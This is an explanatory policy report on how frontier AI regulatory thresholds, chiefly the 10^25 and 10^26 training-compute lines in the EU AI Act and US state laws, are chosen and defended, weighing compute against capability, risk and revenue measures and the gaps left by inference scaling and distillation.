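# How to justify where a frontier AI regulatory threshold is drawn

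## The thresholds in force and the two objections to them

A frontier AI threshold is the point, set in a law or a company policy, above which the developer of an AI model has extra duties. Frontier models are general-purpose models (able to write, code and reason across many tasks) that rank among the most capable of their time. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have each adopted a threshold since 2024, and members of the US Congress have proposed more. Most of these laws and proposals define the threshold as an amount of computation, which is 10^25 operations in Europe and 10^26 in the American states. Critics ask why the threshold was set at that level and whether it will stay there.

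### Training compute and the reason for a line

An AI model learns by adjusting a very large set of internal numbers until its predictions improve. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single arithmetic step. FLOP here is a count, not a speed. A law review article, *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, compares the amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled. On that analogy, a chip's operations per second are the speedometer reading.

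A computer performing 10^18 operations a second would take about 116 days to reach 10^25 operations and ten times as long, more than three years, to reach 10^26. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining frontier model*, reports that in June 2025 the research group Epoch AI knew of 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25, from 12 developers, and that far fewer were above 10^26.

The two figures count slightly different things. Published estimates often include only the final pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model learns from most of its data. The EU counts everything a developer does to raise the model's abilities before release, including fine-tuning (further training on narrower material) and generating artificial training data. The three American states count the original run plus later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward).

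Testing a model for dangerous abilities, writing safety plans and hiring auditors all cost money, and the great majority of AI models could not plausibly help anyone build a weapon. Regulators therefore need a cheap way to decide which models to examine closely. Training compute suits this purpose because developers can estimate it before training begins and outsiders can check it afterwards. It is also expensive, so a high threshold exempts universities and small companies. Compute also roughly tracks ability. As it rises along with data and model size, a model's prediction errors fall along a fairly smooth curve, which researchers call a scaling law, though its practical abilities rise less evenly.

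That makes compute an easily measured proxy for what the rule is meant to address. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* therefore recommends using the threshold as a filter that prompts closer scrutiny, with some way to update it.

### Five kinds of line

A compute threshold, such as 10^26 operations, is one way to identify the models that matter. Another is a capability threshold, which requires safeguards for any model that has or may have a specified dangerous ability. OpenAI's internal policy, for example, sorts models by "High" and "Critical" abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The company classed the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High in biology on its release in August 2025.

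A risk threshold is the most risk a regulator will tolerate, considering both the likelihood and the severity of harm. Under the Great American AI Act, a draft House bill, licensed auditors would judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", as Rep. Obernolte's office puts it in its *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. This standard is a risk threshold without a numerical limit.

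Harm thresholds set the size of the disaster that a law is meant to prevent. California's is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Developers use the threshold to determine which dangers to assess before a model causes such harm. Finally, company-size thresholds, such as annual revenue above $500 million, identify the firms able to bear a heavier burden.

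One statute can use several of these. California's SB 53 sets compute, revenue and harm thresholds, and it requires the largest developers to describe their own capability thresholds. So "the threshold" in a public argument may mean any of five things, and a reason that supports one may not support the others.

### What crossing each line triggers

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained on more than 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk (European Commission, *Article 51*). A provider may contest this by showing from the model's abilities that it poses no such risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission may also designate a model on other grounds, whatever its compute. The threshold therefore mostly shifts the burden of proof to the provider.

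The American threshold works as a definition. Under California's SB 53, reproduced in the online archive AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a general-purpose model is a frontier model if and only if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of how capable it is. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in March 2026, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) repeat California's definition almost word for word. The House draft keeps 10^26 but exempts any developer with revenue of $50 million or less, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026).

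| Law or draft | Status in December 2026 | Line | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | More than 10^25 operations (a presumption) | Notify the Commission; assess and reduce risks; report incidents |
| California SB 53 | Enacted September 2025 | More than 10^26 operations | Publish a short report on each model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Above $500 million revenue: also publish and follow a safety framework and summarise risk assessments |
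| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Same as California | California's two tiers of duty, with incident reports within 72 hours. Above $500 million: also file a disclosure statement with the state and share the regulator's costs |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026; frameworks and audits from January 2028 | Same as California | New York's duties in outline. Above $500 million: also a yearly audit by an independent third party |
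| Great American AI Act | House discussion draft, June 2026 | More than 10^26 operations and revenue above $50 million | Publish a report on each model; report incidents within 15 days. Above $500 million: also a safety framework and licensed auditors |

The consequences of crossing the thresholds differ far more than the thresholds themselves. A California developer that has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations but earns less than $500 million a year must report on each new model, giving a website, a means of contact, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. It must also report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control over the model that causes injury, and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. But the civil penalties in the California and New York statutes apply only to large developers, so the smaller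 firm faces no fine under them for breaching these duties.

In California, larger firms must follow the safety framework they publish, and they face penalties of up to 1 million dollars per violation. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the bill requires these firms to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk, but even for them it sets no particular standard for what they disclose.

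New York and Illinois go a little further and bar large developers from operating a frontier model there without a current filing. The filing covers names, addresses and ownership. It does not certify that the model is safe, and the section requiring it gives the state no discretion to refuse a model as too dangerous.

European law has more force. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, a provider of any general-purpose model must already keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. The duties above 10^25 add to these. Enforcement began a year after the duties did, according to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate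 models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros.

Three bills in Congress would go further than this. The SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act would each set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department with an evaluation regime for advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). MONITOR would also require approval before any advanced model is released.

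These differences affect how much justification a threshold needs. A developer wrongly caught by California's lower tier spends an afternoon writing a web page, while one wrongly caught by a licensing rule may lose months of sales, or the product. Evidence good enough to justify 10^26 as the trigger for a report could be inadequate to justify it as the trigger for a ban, so a defense of the threshold is incomplete unless it specifies what the threshold triggers.

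### The charge of arbitrariness

Suppose two rich companies each train a model, one using 9.9 × 10^25 operations and the other 1.01 × 10^26. Prediction error falls smoothly with compute, so a tester who did not know which model was which could hardly tell them apart by that 2% difference. Under the Illinois act, the second company must still report incidents to the state and, from 2028, publish a safety framework and pay for an audit every year. The first company has none of these duties. Law is supposed to treat like cases alike, but here it treats two nearly identical cases very differently because of a fact that nobody thinks matters in itself. Moving the threshold does not help, because any new threshold would separate another pair of nearly identical models.

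The jumps in ability that researchers have seen as models scale up give a defender no reason to choose 10^25 or 10^26 operations in particular. If dangerous abilities appeared abruptly at a known amount of compute, a legislature could draw its line there and the objection would fail. But the jumps came at different amounts of compute for different models and tasks. Early versions of GPT-3, a 2020 language model, scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and performance then rose well above chance at around 2 × 10^22 operations, one five-thousandth of the American threshold. Some researchers also attribute the jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual progress until a model starts getting whole answers right.

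The disagreement between governments makes the thresholds harder to defend. Two sets of legislators, worried about much the same disasters, chose numbers a factor of ten apart. Part of the gap may reflect design, because a threshold that providers can contest can reasonably be set lower than one they cannot. Even so, it is hard to believe that the legislators' reasons dictated either number.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, concludes in its August 2026 critique *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that "there is no strong technical basis for these definitions". Much of its case concerns small models made from large ones, rather than neighbouring models. Developers can give a small model much of a large one's behaviour at a fraction of the training cost, for instance by distillation, which means training the small model on the large one's outputs. Models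 with identical abilities can then fall under different rules.

A better measure than compute would resolve that complaint. The complaint about neighbours would remain even with a perfect measure. If regulators could score dangerousness exactly on a scale of 100 and set the line at 70, someone would still ask what is so different about 69.9. People call both problems "arbitrariness", but answering one doesn't answer the other.

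### The slippery slope

Someone who presses the slippery-slope objection can accept today's threshold, since a modest reporting duty on a few very rich companies may be sensible. They fear the precedent. Once a legislature has adopted 10^26, somebody will propose 10^25, and the defenders of 10^26 will have to explain what is wrong with it. If their only argument was that the line had to go somewhere, the same argument will support 10^25, and later 10^24. Each step is no larger than the one before and follows its precedent. On this view, anyone who would find the far end intolerable should refuse the first step.

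Lawmakers will also always have a respectable reason to lower the threshold again, because better algorithms steadily reduce the compute needed to reach a given ability. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research estimating that these improvements are equivalent to doubling the training budget every nine months. At that pace, the compute needed for the same ability falls tenfold in about two and a half years, which is the full difference between the American and European thresholds. A lawmaker who wants to keep covering the same abilities has to keep lowering the threshold, which will bring in developers with ever smaller budgets.

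The statutes lend the worry some support. California's legislature found in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". Starting by 1 January 2027, the California Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions. The European Commission must amend its thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and can do so by delegated act, which needs no new statute. A proposal to lower the American threshold to 10^25 is already in dispute.

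The obligations attached to a threshold can also grow while the number stays the same. California required publication in September 2025. Ten months later Illinois added annual audits, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes as a significant step beyond the other states. By December 2026 a licensing bill was before Congress. New York's regulator may consider further reporting requirements without returning to the legislature. A company that accepted the 10^26 threshold in 2025 because crossing it meant publishing a document has some reason to feel that the bargain is changing.

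But the number itself has been steady. President Biden's executive order used 10^26 in October 2023, and after President Trump revoked the order, three states and the House draft still adopted the same figure. New York narrowed its law in March 2026 with amendments that dropped coverage of distilled models. California's annual review is supposed to keep the definition on models "at the frontier", which could raise the threshold as developers train larger models. People who want strict rules therefore have reason to fear the opposite slippery slope, in which each revision exempts a few more companies.

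The history of 10^26 shows why the two objections need different answers. The threshold has lasted three years without a strong derivation, while even a well-reasoned one could be gone after a single election. Predicting whether a line will move means predicting what legislatures and regulators will do, based on who has the power to change the line, by what procedure and under what pressure. That evidence doesn't explain to a company at 1.01 × 10^26 why it should pay for a yearly audit when a company just below the line does not.

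## Deciding what the line is for and what it should measure

When a company asks why it falls above the line, the answer should start with what the line decides about it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) splits the design of a threshold into five questions that affect one another: which risks the law aims to counter, which models could pose them, what measurable feature those models share, at what value of that feature concern should begin, and what the law should require above that value. The number is the fourth question, but public debate tends to start with it, which is one reason defenders of 10^26 struggle to explain what a different number would get wrong.

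### Filters and final decisions

Suppose that developers release 200 general-purpose models in a year and that three of them could give real help to someone building a weapon. A legislature sets a threshold using a crude measure, and 30 models exceed it, including the three dangerous ones. If developers must test any model above the threshold and report the results, 27 models are tested unnecessarily. If developers may not train any model above the threshold, 27 harmless models are never built, and nobody learns that they would have been harmless because there are no models to test.

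Now suppose the line catches only two of the three. The third model is released without examination, whether the line triggers a test or a ban. So a filter, meaning a line that selects models for a closer look, can catch far too many models without much harm, but missing one is nearly as serious as it is with a ban. That is a reason to set a filter low, or to give the regulator some other way to reach the models below it. Where the line itself determines what a developer may do, errors in both directions are serious.

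Heim and Koessler argue that crude measures should trigger only light duties that a developer can later shed, while burdensome or definitive duties should wait for better measures. They also argue that stricter duties should have higher thresholds. Heim and Koessler would let compute alone trigger a few precautions, such as guarding a model against theft, provided that the developer can relax them once tests show the model to be safe. Regulators in other fields already work this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and conducts a thorough study only if it does.

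The European threshold fits this description fairly well, since testing follows it and a provider can contest the presumption. The American state laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as oversight through transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, fit about half of it. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains SB 53 as a way of generating evidence about AI risks for later policy, so its threshold is a filter that decides who must supply evidence. But Heim and Koessler's scheme also has a second stage, in which test results determine what safeguards the law requires. In California, the developer writes that stage itself in its own safety framework.

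Some California bills from December 2026 would use lines to make final decisions. According to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), SB 27 would limit the share of computing power that developers may put into AI research, delay their use of new models in that research, and potentially set absolute limits on how far capabilities may advance. The government would decide where the limits move. SB 11 would impose a moratorium. The duties attached to California's existing line may also grow. In a November press release, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the Governor of California announced next steps on mandatory safety standards. If those standards apply at the existing 10^26 threshold, that number will have to be justified again.

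### The case for training compute

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by a group that Governor Newsom convened, advises lawmakers by default to choose the measure that matches the intent of the rule. It sorts the possible measures into four kinds, based on the developer (such as its headcount), the money or compute used to build the model, the model itself (such as its score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities) and the model's impact (such as its number of commercial users). Under this advice, a law to protect start-ups would use headcount or revenue, and a law to prevent dangerous misuse would use test results. Lawmakers who worry about weapons have mostly chosen compute rather than test results.

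Timing explains much of that choice. A developer has to estimate its compute in advance for its own budget. The California Report points out that test results exist only once there is a model to test, and effects on the public only after release. A legislature that wants developers to protect a model from theft during training therefore can't make that duty depend on tests run afterwards.

Heim and Koessler add three practical arguments for using compute. First, a cloud company that rents out chips can confirm how much computation a customer used without seeing the customer's data or designs, whereas checking a claim about a model's abilities may require access to the model. This helps less where a developer owns its data centres, because no outside company records its usage. Second, a compute threshold is hard to dodge at any given moment, because with the same algorithm and architecture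 a smaller training run produces a weaker model. A test score is easier to fake, because a company can design a model that does badly on the test but keeps the ability being tested. Third, compute tracks a developer's wealth. At 2024 rental prices, Heim and Koessler estimate that a final training run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million, excluding staff and earlier experiments.

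These advantages all help the administrator. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that the case for compute as a measure of danger is much weaker. Training compute correlates with prediction error, prediction error with abilities, and abilities with risk, but each correlation is loose. Risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself, and compute measures neither. Among the eleven measures they compare, compute gets only "medium" for its correlation with risk, while capability tests do somewhat better and direct risk estimates better still. Compute scores "high" on ease of measurement, resistance to evasion and checking by outsiders. Heim and Koessler therefore advise using it only as a filter.

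### Two objections from 2024 and a reply

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) challenges the link between compute and risk. Sara Hooker then headed Cohere For AI, the research arm of a company that sells language models. She tracked a public leaderboard on which the best models with up to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) went from an average score of about 39% to about 77% in two years. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed BLOOM, which had 176 billion. Hooker attributes these gains to better data, better training methods and techniques that developers apply after the main training run.

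These comparisons prove less than they seem to because they count parameters rather than training operations and often compare an old large model with a newer small one. They show that a fixed threshold loses its meaning over time, but not that among models from the same year, the dangerous one is likely to be small.

Hooker's evidence about biology is harder to answer. President Biden's 2023 executive order tried to tie compute to a particular danger by setting a separate, lower line of 10^23 operations for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. One such model, xTrimoPGLM, exceeded the line sixfold, and Hooker saw no sign that it posed a decidedly different risk from its predecessors. Developers could also easily avoid the lower line by keeping biological data just below half of the training mix. A general model that had learned a good deal of biology, such as Galactica, would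 probably not have counted as biological.

Hooker also lists factors that a count of operations misses. Two models can have identical counts even if only one has had safety training. Several weak models working in sequence can do more than any of them alone, and the rules did not specify whether to add their counts together. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer that draws on the essay, adds that attention to future giant models can divert safety staff from existing risks.

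Hooker proposes an index of several measures, including tests for whatever risks a government names, with extra scrutiny for the top 5 to 10% of models each year. This would keep the threshold from becoming outdated. But the law would lose most of what made compute attractive, because no developer could know before training whether its model would rank in the top tenth, which depends on what its competitors release.

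Dean Ball, a policy analyst, made a different objection in spring 2024 in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*. He argued that size-based rules work tolerably in American banking law because companies generally want to grow, whereas compute is an expense they want to cut. A developer that can get the same model from fewer operations will do so even without a law, and a compute threshold gives it one more reason. Ball expected that if regulators raise the threshold to keep pace with the largest models, it will cover only the few companies that already test their models carefully. If they leave it alone, cheaper computing will push much of the industry over it.

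Heim and Koessler regard gains in efficiency as ordinary progress rather than evasion, because no developer can simply decide to use less compute and keep the same abilities. That distinction matters for judging a developer's conduct, but capable models end up below the line either way. But the largest developers have put much of the compute they saved into bigger training runs. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) finds that any fixed line will catch more models every year, which is the second future Ball describes. Ball was also willing to keep reporting requirements for the very largest training runs, so in practice his position is closer to Heim and Koessler's than the title of his essay suggests. All three accept compute as a reason to ask questions about a model, but not as a final judgment of it.

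Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* uses this point to answer both critics. The article appeared in autumn 2024, after Newsom had asked whether a law should look at a model's computation or evaluate its actual risks. It argues that this is a false choice because a regulator needs some way to decide which models to evaluate. Without a filter, every new model would need expensive tests for dangerous abilities, which OpenAI or Google could afford but many start-ups could not. The number of users would be a poor substitute for computation because it is known only after release.

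A two-stage test that uses compute as the first filter is a good answer to the complaint that compute catches harmless models, because the second stage screens them out. But it doesn't help with dangerous models that the filter misses, and since 2024 the more important question has been how many of those exist.

### Abilities that training compute does not count

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a long chain of reasoning before it answers and does better on many tasks the longer it is allowed to compute. This computation happens during inference, the stage after training when a model responds to users, and compute thresholds do not count it. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) surveyed the EU's AI Act, the revoked American executive order and Britain's emerging code of practice and found that none of them attaches any duty to inference.

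Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives a rule of thumb for the size of the gap. Treat every tenfold increase in computation as one step. Earlier research suggests that one step of inference is often worth between half a step and a full step of pre-training, and Ord takes 0.7 as a working value:

effective steps = steps of pre-training + 0.7 × steps of inference

A model with 10^24 operations of pre-training that spends 10,000 times the usual computation on an answer then comes out at 24 + (0.7 × 4) = 26.8. It should perform about as well as a model pre-trained with nearly 10^27 operations, although its own training compute is a hundredth of the American threshold and a tenth of the European one. By the same rule, a model trained with 10^25 operations needs roughly 27 times the usual inference to match one trained with 10^26, and a model trained with 10^24 needs about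 700 times. If a step of inference is worth only half a step of pre-training, those multiples rise to 100 and 10,000.

Multiples of that size occur in practice. OpenAI has shown its o3 model using 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model, o1-mini. Ord gives two cautions about the rule, though. Many techniques reach a plateau where more computing time stops helping, and raising that plateau takes research. The gains are also largest on tasks where someone can check the answer, such as mathematics and programming. Finding a working attack on software looks like that kind of task, but designing a pathogen looks less like it because checking the design would need a laboratory. So the compute line probably misses more in cybersecurity than in biology.

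Distillation also lets developers keep the training run small, and Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes how a distilled model could stay below 10^25 operations. As *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes, distillation makes longer inference more practical, and it moves capable models onto hardware that users own, where a regulator has no cloud company to ask for information. Fine-tuning somebody else's model takes even less compute, typically under 1% of that used in the original run, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

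OpenAI's small models are the clearest case. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, observe that o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding only a few months after o1 came out. They consider it unlikely that the mini models crossed 10^26 operations of training compute, though nobody outside OpenAI knows the exact figures.

In 2024, Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training compute, because fine-tuning usually added about 1%, and at most about 14% for any large model they knew of. They thought later enhancements were unlikely to let a model skip several generations of scaling. By mid-2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan were reporting industry estimates that 10 to 20% of training compute went into later stages, and many observers expected that share to rise. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites pre-training compute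 as a good example of how a proxy can go wrong. European and American laws count fine-tuning compute but leave out the compute used when a model answers.

A legislature could also try to count inference compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* proposes adding the logarithms of training and inference compute, each with its own weight, which has the same form as Ord's rule. Ord sees a serious problem with any such law. Whether it covered a model would depend on how somebody used it, whereas a training threshold identifies a dangerous model regardless of use. The same model would cross the line for a customer who lets it compute all night and stay below it for one who wants a quick reply. He suggests covering every model above 10^26 operations, and also any model above a smaller figure, perhaps 10^24, that has been trained to make use of long inference. He admits that this is more complicated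 and less clear-cut.

Ansari argues that compute thresholds remain useful for a first screening but are not enough on their own. That is the right conclusion for a filter, and a legislature whose filter misses models needs to add another way to cover them. European law has one. Fenwick notes that it allows classification by other technical tools, including benchmarks, and the Commission can designate a model regardless of its compute. The American state definitions have no such alternative.

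### Measuring the company instead

In the 2025 Carnegie paper that discusses OpenAI's mini models, Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan propose that the law identify the companies that build the most advanced models instead of trying to identify dangerous models. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration.

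One argument for a company trigger is that legislators without technical training can understand a company's research budget and place in the industry, which also change more slowly than its models do. A company trigger covers o1-mini and o3-mini without anyone having to work out their compute. It also avoids questions that a compute rule has to answer and that states may answer differently. One is whether a developer should count the operations of a training run that failed and restarted. Another is what it should count if a covered model invents a more efficient architecture, and the next model uses it and stays below the line.

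Regulating companies rather than individual models also lets the law address dangers that do not belong to any one model. A company may fail to protect an algorithm that a foreign government wants to steal, fail to vet an employee who sabotages its safety systems, or run hundreds of small models together as a team. To Ball and Ramakrishnan, AI companies seem more like banks than drug makers. Regulators approve medicines one product at a time because a finished pill does not usually become more dangerous through something its maker does later. They supervise banks as whole institutions because a failure in a bank's processes can turn a safe product into a risky one overnight. A company regime also does not need to define a "new model", because the developer reports at regular intervals on the abilities and dangers it has found in anything it is training, storing or offering.

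They reject using dangerous abilities directly as the legal trigger because, if finding one brings a company under regulation, the company has a motive not to look. That would be especially harmful now, when the public depends on developers' own testing for most of what it knows. The objection is strongest where the ability decides whether the law applies at all. It is much weaker where another measure has already brought the company under the law and the law requires it to test. This is another reason to make compute or company size the first test and capability the second.

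Ball and Ramakrishnan consider the objection that a company could avoid their proposed limit by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. They reply that banking and labour law already have tests for common control, and that with so few firms at the frontier the manoeuvre would be easy to spot. They largely concede a harder objection, that dangerous abilities may spread to companies far behind the frontier, which a company-size rule would miss. They say they have no very good answer if that happens, but that the leading firms would still need their own rules.

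Ball's 2024 argument points to a problem with spending triggers that the 2025 paper does not address. If compute is an expense that companies want to cut, so is research spending. A spending trigger therefore has a little of the same effect as a compute trigger, though the whole budget of a leading laboratory is harder to shrink than one training run. Revenue triggers avoid this problem because companies want more revenue, which supports the revenue tests that state legislatures have written into their upper tiers. Revenue is also easy to establish. California's test uses the preceding calendar year and includes the revenue of a developer's affiliates, so a company can find the figure in its accounts and an auditor can confirm it.

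Revenue shows a company's ability to pay, not how dangerous its models are. A laboratory with billions from investors and no product on sale could train the most capable model in the world and stay below $500 million in revenue. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test would cover it. Revenue alone would also cover a supermarket chain, so it has to be combined with a measure related to AI. The state laws pair it with compute, so neither tier covers a rich company whose models all stay below 10^26 operations, even if those models are dangerous.

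Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe an intermediate design that they consider sensible. A developer is covered once it has a single model above 10^26 operations, and its duties then extend to its risky activities generally. For an American legislature, this would be a smaller change than a new trigger, since the definitions of a covered developer already start from a model.

### Scoring the measures against California's statute

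When California's Department of Technology conducts its yearly review of the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, section 22757.14(b) of the state's Business and Professions Code requires it to consider five things. The first is the thresholds in international standards and federal rules, and where a federal definition exists, the department must align with it as far as the purposes of the state law allow. The second is input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government. The third is how early a developer can tell that the law will cover it, with earlier being better. The fourth is how complicated that determination is, and the fifth is whether anyone other than the developer can verify it.

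The third factor closely resembles the California Report's discussion of timing. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, said in a July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, that the amendments drew on the working group's recommendations.

None of the five factors covers whether a measure tracks danger. The case for considering accuracy comes from subsection (a), under which the definitions should reflect technological developments and the scientific literature and should apply to models at the frontier. A reviewer who looked only at subsection (b) would favour the measure that is easiest to administer, however little it had to do with risk. The table therefore adds accuracy as its last column. It leaves out consultation, which is a procedure and favours no measure over another. The entries for compute, capability and risk draw on Heim and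 Koessler's rankings and their discussion of each measure. They did not rank revenue, so that row is based on the reasoning above.

| Measure | Used in other rules | Known before training | Simple to determine | Outsiders can verify | Tracks danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Widely: EU Act, House draft | Yes, as an estimate | Mostly; disputes over what to count | High where a cloud company holds records | Medium, and falling |
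| Capability | Partly: one EU route to classification | No | Medium; results shift with the wording of a test | Medium; may need access to the model | Medium to high |
| Risk | Rarely, and without a number | Only as a rough estimate | Low | Medium | High in principle; methods immature |
| Revenue | Widely in American laws and drafts | Yes, from last year's accounts | High | High | Almost none |

Judged by the statute's factors, revenue does best and compute second, though both do poorly on accuracy. Capability is nearly the reverse, doing well on accuracy and poorly on most of the other factors. The first factor, consistency with federal law and international standards, could decide the question, since a federal law that used 10^26 would favor the same number in California's definition. It is less clear whether Europe's 10^25 counts, because the statute refers to international standards and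 a foreign law may not be one.

The scores support using the measures in sequence, with compute and revenue to select the companies and capability tests to decide what they must do. They also suggest that the department could recommend keeping a compute line and adding a clause for models that perform as well as those above it. Transformer notes that versions of SB 1047, California's vetoed 2024 bill, had such a clause, and calls it "a bit of a fudge". Adding it would make the rule less simple and give less advance warning. Most of that burden would fall on developers close to the frontier, who run the relevant benchmarks anyway. The clause could borrow its wording from *Frontier AI Auditing*, which defines frontier AI as systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of general tests. Setting such levels for dangerous abilities is a separate problem.

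The table is much less useful for a ban on training. A legislature that wants to forbid a training run has to decide before the run begins, when it can know the planned compute, the budget and the company's accounts but not what the model will be able to do. The only measures available in time are the ones with the weakest connection to danger, and errors in this kind of line have the worst consequences. Staged permission would ease the problem by letting a developer train up to some point, test, and continue only if the results were acceptable. But Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a model's abilities are hardest to establish during training, so the tests at each stage would have to be better than the ones developers have now.

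## Choosing the number for a compute threshold

A legislature that has chosen training compute as its first filter must still choose a number. The two thresholds now in force took shape within six weeks of each other in late 2023, when GPT-4 was the most capable model on the market. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4. The European threshold is about half that figure, and the American threshold is about five times that figure.

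### Where 10^26 and 10^25 came from

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required companies to tell the government about their plans, security measures and safety tests for the most powerful models. The Secretary of Commerce had to define which models were dangerous enough to qualify, and the order set a threshold of 10^26 operations as a stopgap until then. Henshall (2023) reported in *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far* that Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, said experts did not know how to write such a definition.

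Scharre attended a White House briefing on the order, where he says an official explained that the administration wanted a threshold that would miss existing models but probably catch the next generation. CIO Dive quotes a senior official as saying that the threshold "will not catch any system currently on the market".

That reason includes a forecast, which proved fairly accurate. The compute behind leading models had been doubling every six months, so a fivefold gap should have closed in about 14 months. It took 16. xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model above 10^26 in the data behind Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). But the threshold covered only some of the new generation. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 3.4 × 10^25, both released the same month as Grok 3.

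The official's reason would also justify many other numbers, such as 5 × 10^25, which would have missed GPT-4 and caught more of its successors. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, Jason Matheny of the research organisation RAND had suggested 10^27 to a Senate subcommittee in April 2023, while a colleague, Jeff Alstott, had proposed 10^26. Another group wanted a threshold slightly above GPT-4's training compute. Officials gave no reason for preferring an exact power of ten, and convenience was probably reason enough.

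President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and Grok 3 exceeded its 10^26 threshold a month later. California enacted the same number that September. A California legislator could still defend 10^26 as familiar, or as a way to confine the law to very expensive models, but could no longer argue, as White House officials had, that every existing model was below it.

The European record contains less reasoning. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites press reports from November 2023 which suggest that negotiators may have started from a figure above 10^26. According to Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023), negotiators had a compromise by 7 December that automatically classed models above 10^25 as "systemic". It also listed other criteria, such as the number of business users, that officials could use to designate models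 individually. None of these accounts explains the reduction.

Commentators disagreed about how many models the European threshold would cover. Fortune (2023) reported that, according to experts, GPT-4 was the only model that would automatically qualify. The law professor Philipp Hacker (2023) called the threshold too high because he knew of only GPT-4, possibly Google's Gemini and one or two others above it.

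Three months later Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted the opposite in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024). Clark's rental costs matched Heim and Koessler's, and adding 50% for bugs and failed runs brought them to about $10 million for 10^25 and $104 million for 10^26. Very few companies had spent $100 million on a single run, but many had spent more than $10 million, and Clark guessed that the French company Mistral was already over the European threshold. Hacker had described the market correctly at the time, but it changed as Clark predicted. By June 2025 Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 had grown to 33, including Mistral Large at an estimated 1.1 × 10^25.

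Legislators who want a better-supported number can start from a model they know, the number of models they can oversee, evidence of dangerous abilities, or the consequences of setting the threshold too high or too low.

### Anchoring on a known model

The simplest approach, which the White House used, is to pick a model that many people have used without disaster, find out how much compute went into it, and set the threshold at that amount or some distance above or below it. In autumn 2024, Transformer suggested setting the threshold above GPT-4's compute and below what people expected GPT-5 to need, and requiring every model above it to be tested for dangerous abilities.

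*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares three compute thresholds by their distance from the frontier. A threshold of 10^26, above the frontier, covers models whose new abilities are hard to predict. A threshold of 10^25, at the frontier, may cover models that already have dangerous abilities. A threshold of 10^24, below it, is the most cautious but may burden developers unnecessarily.

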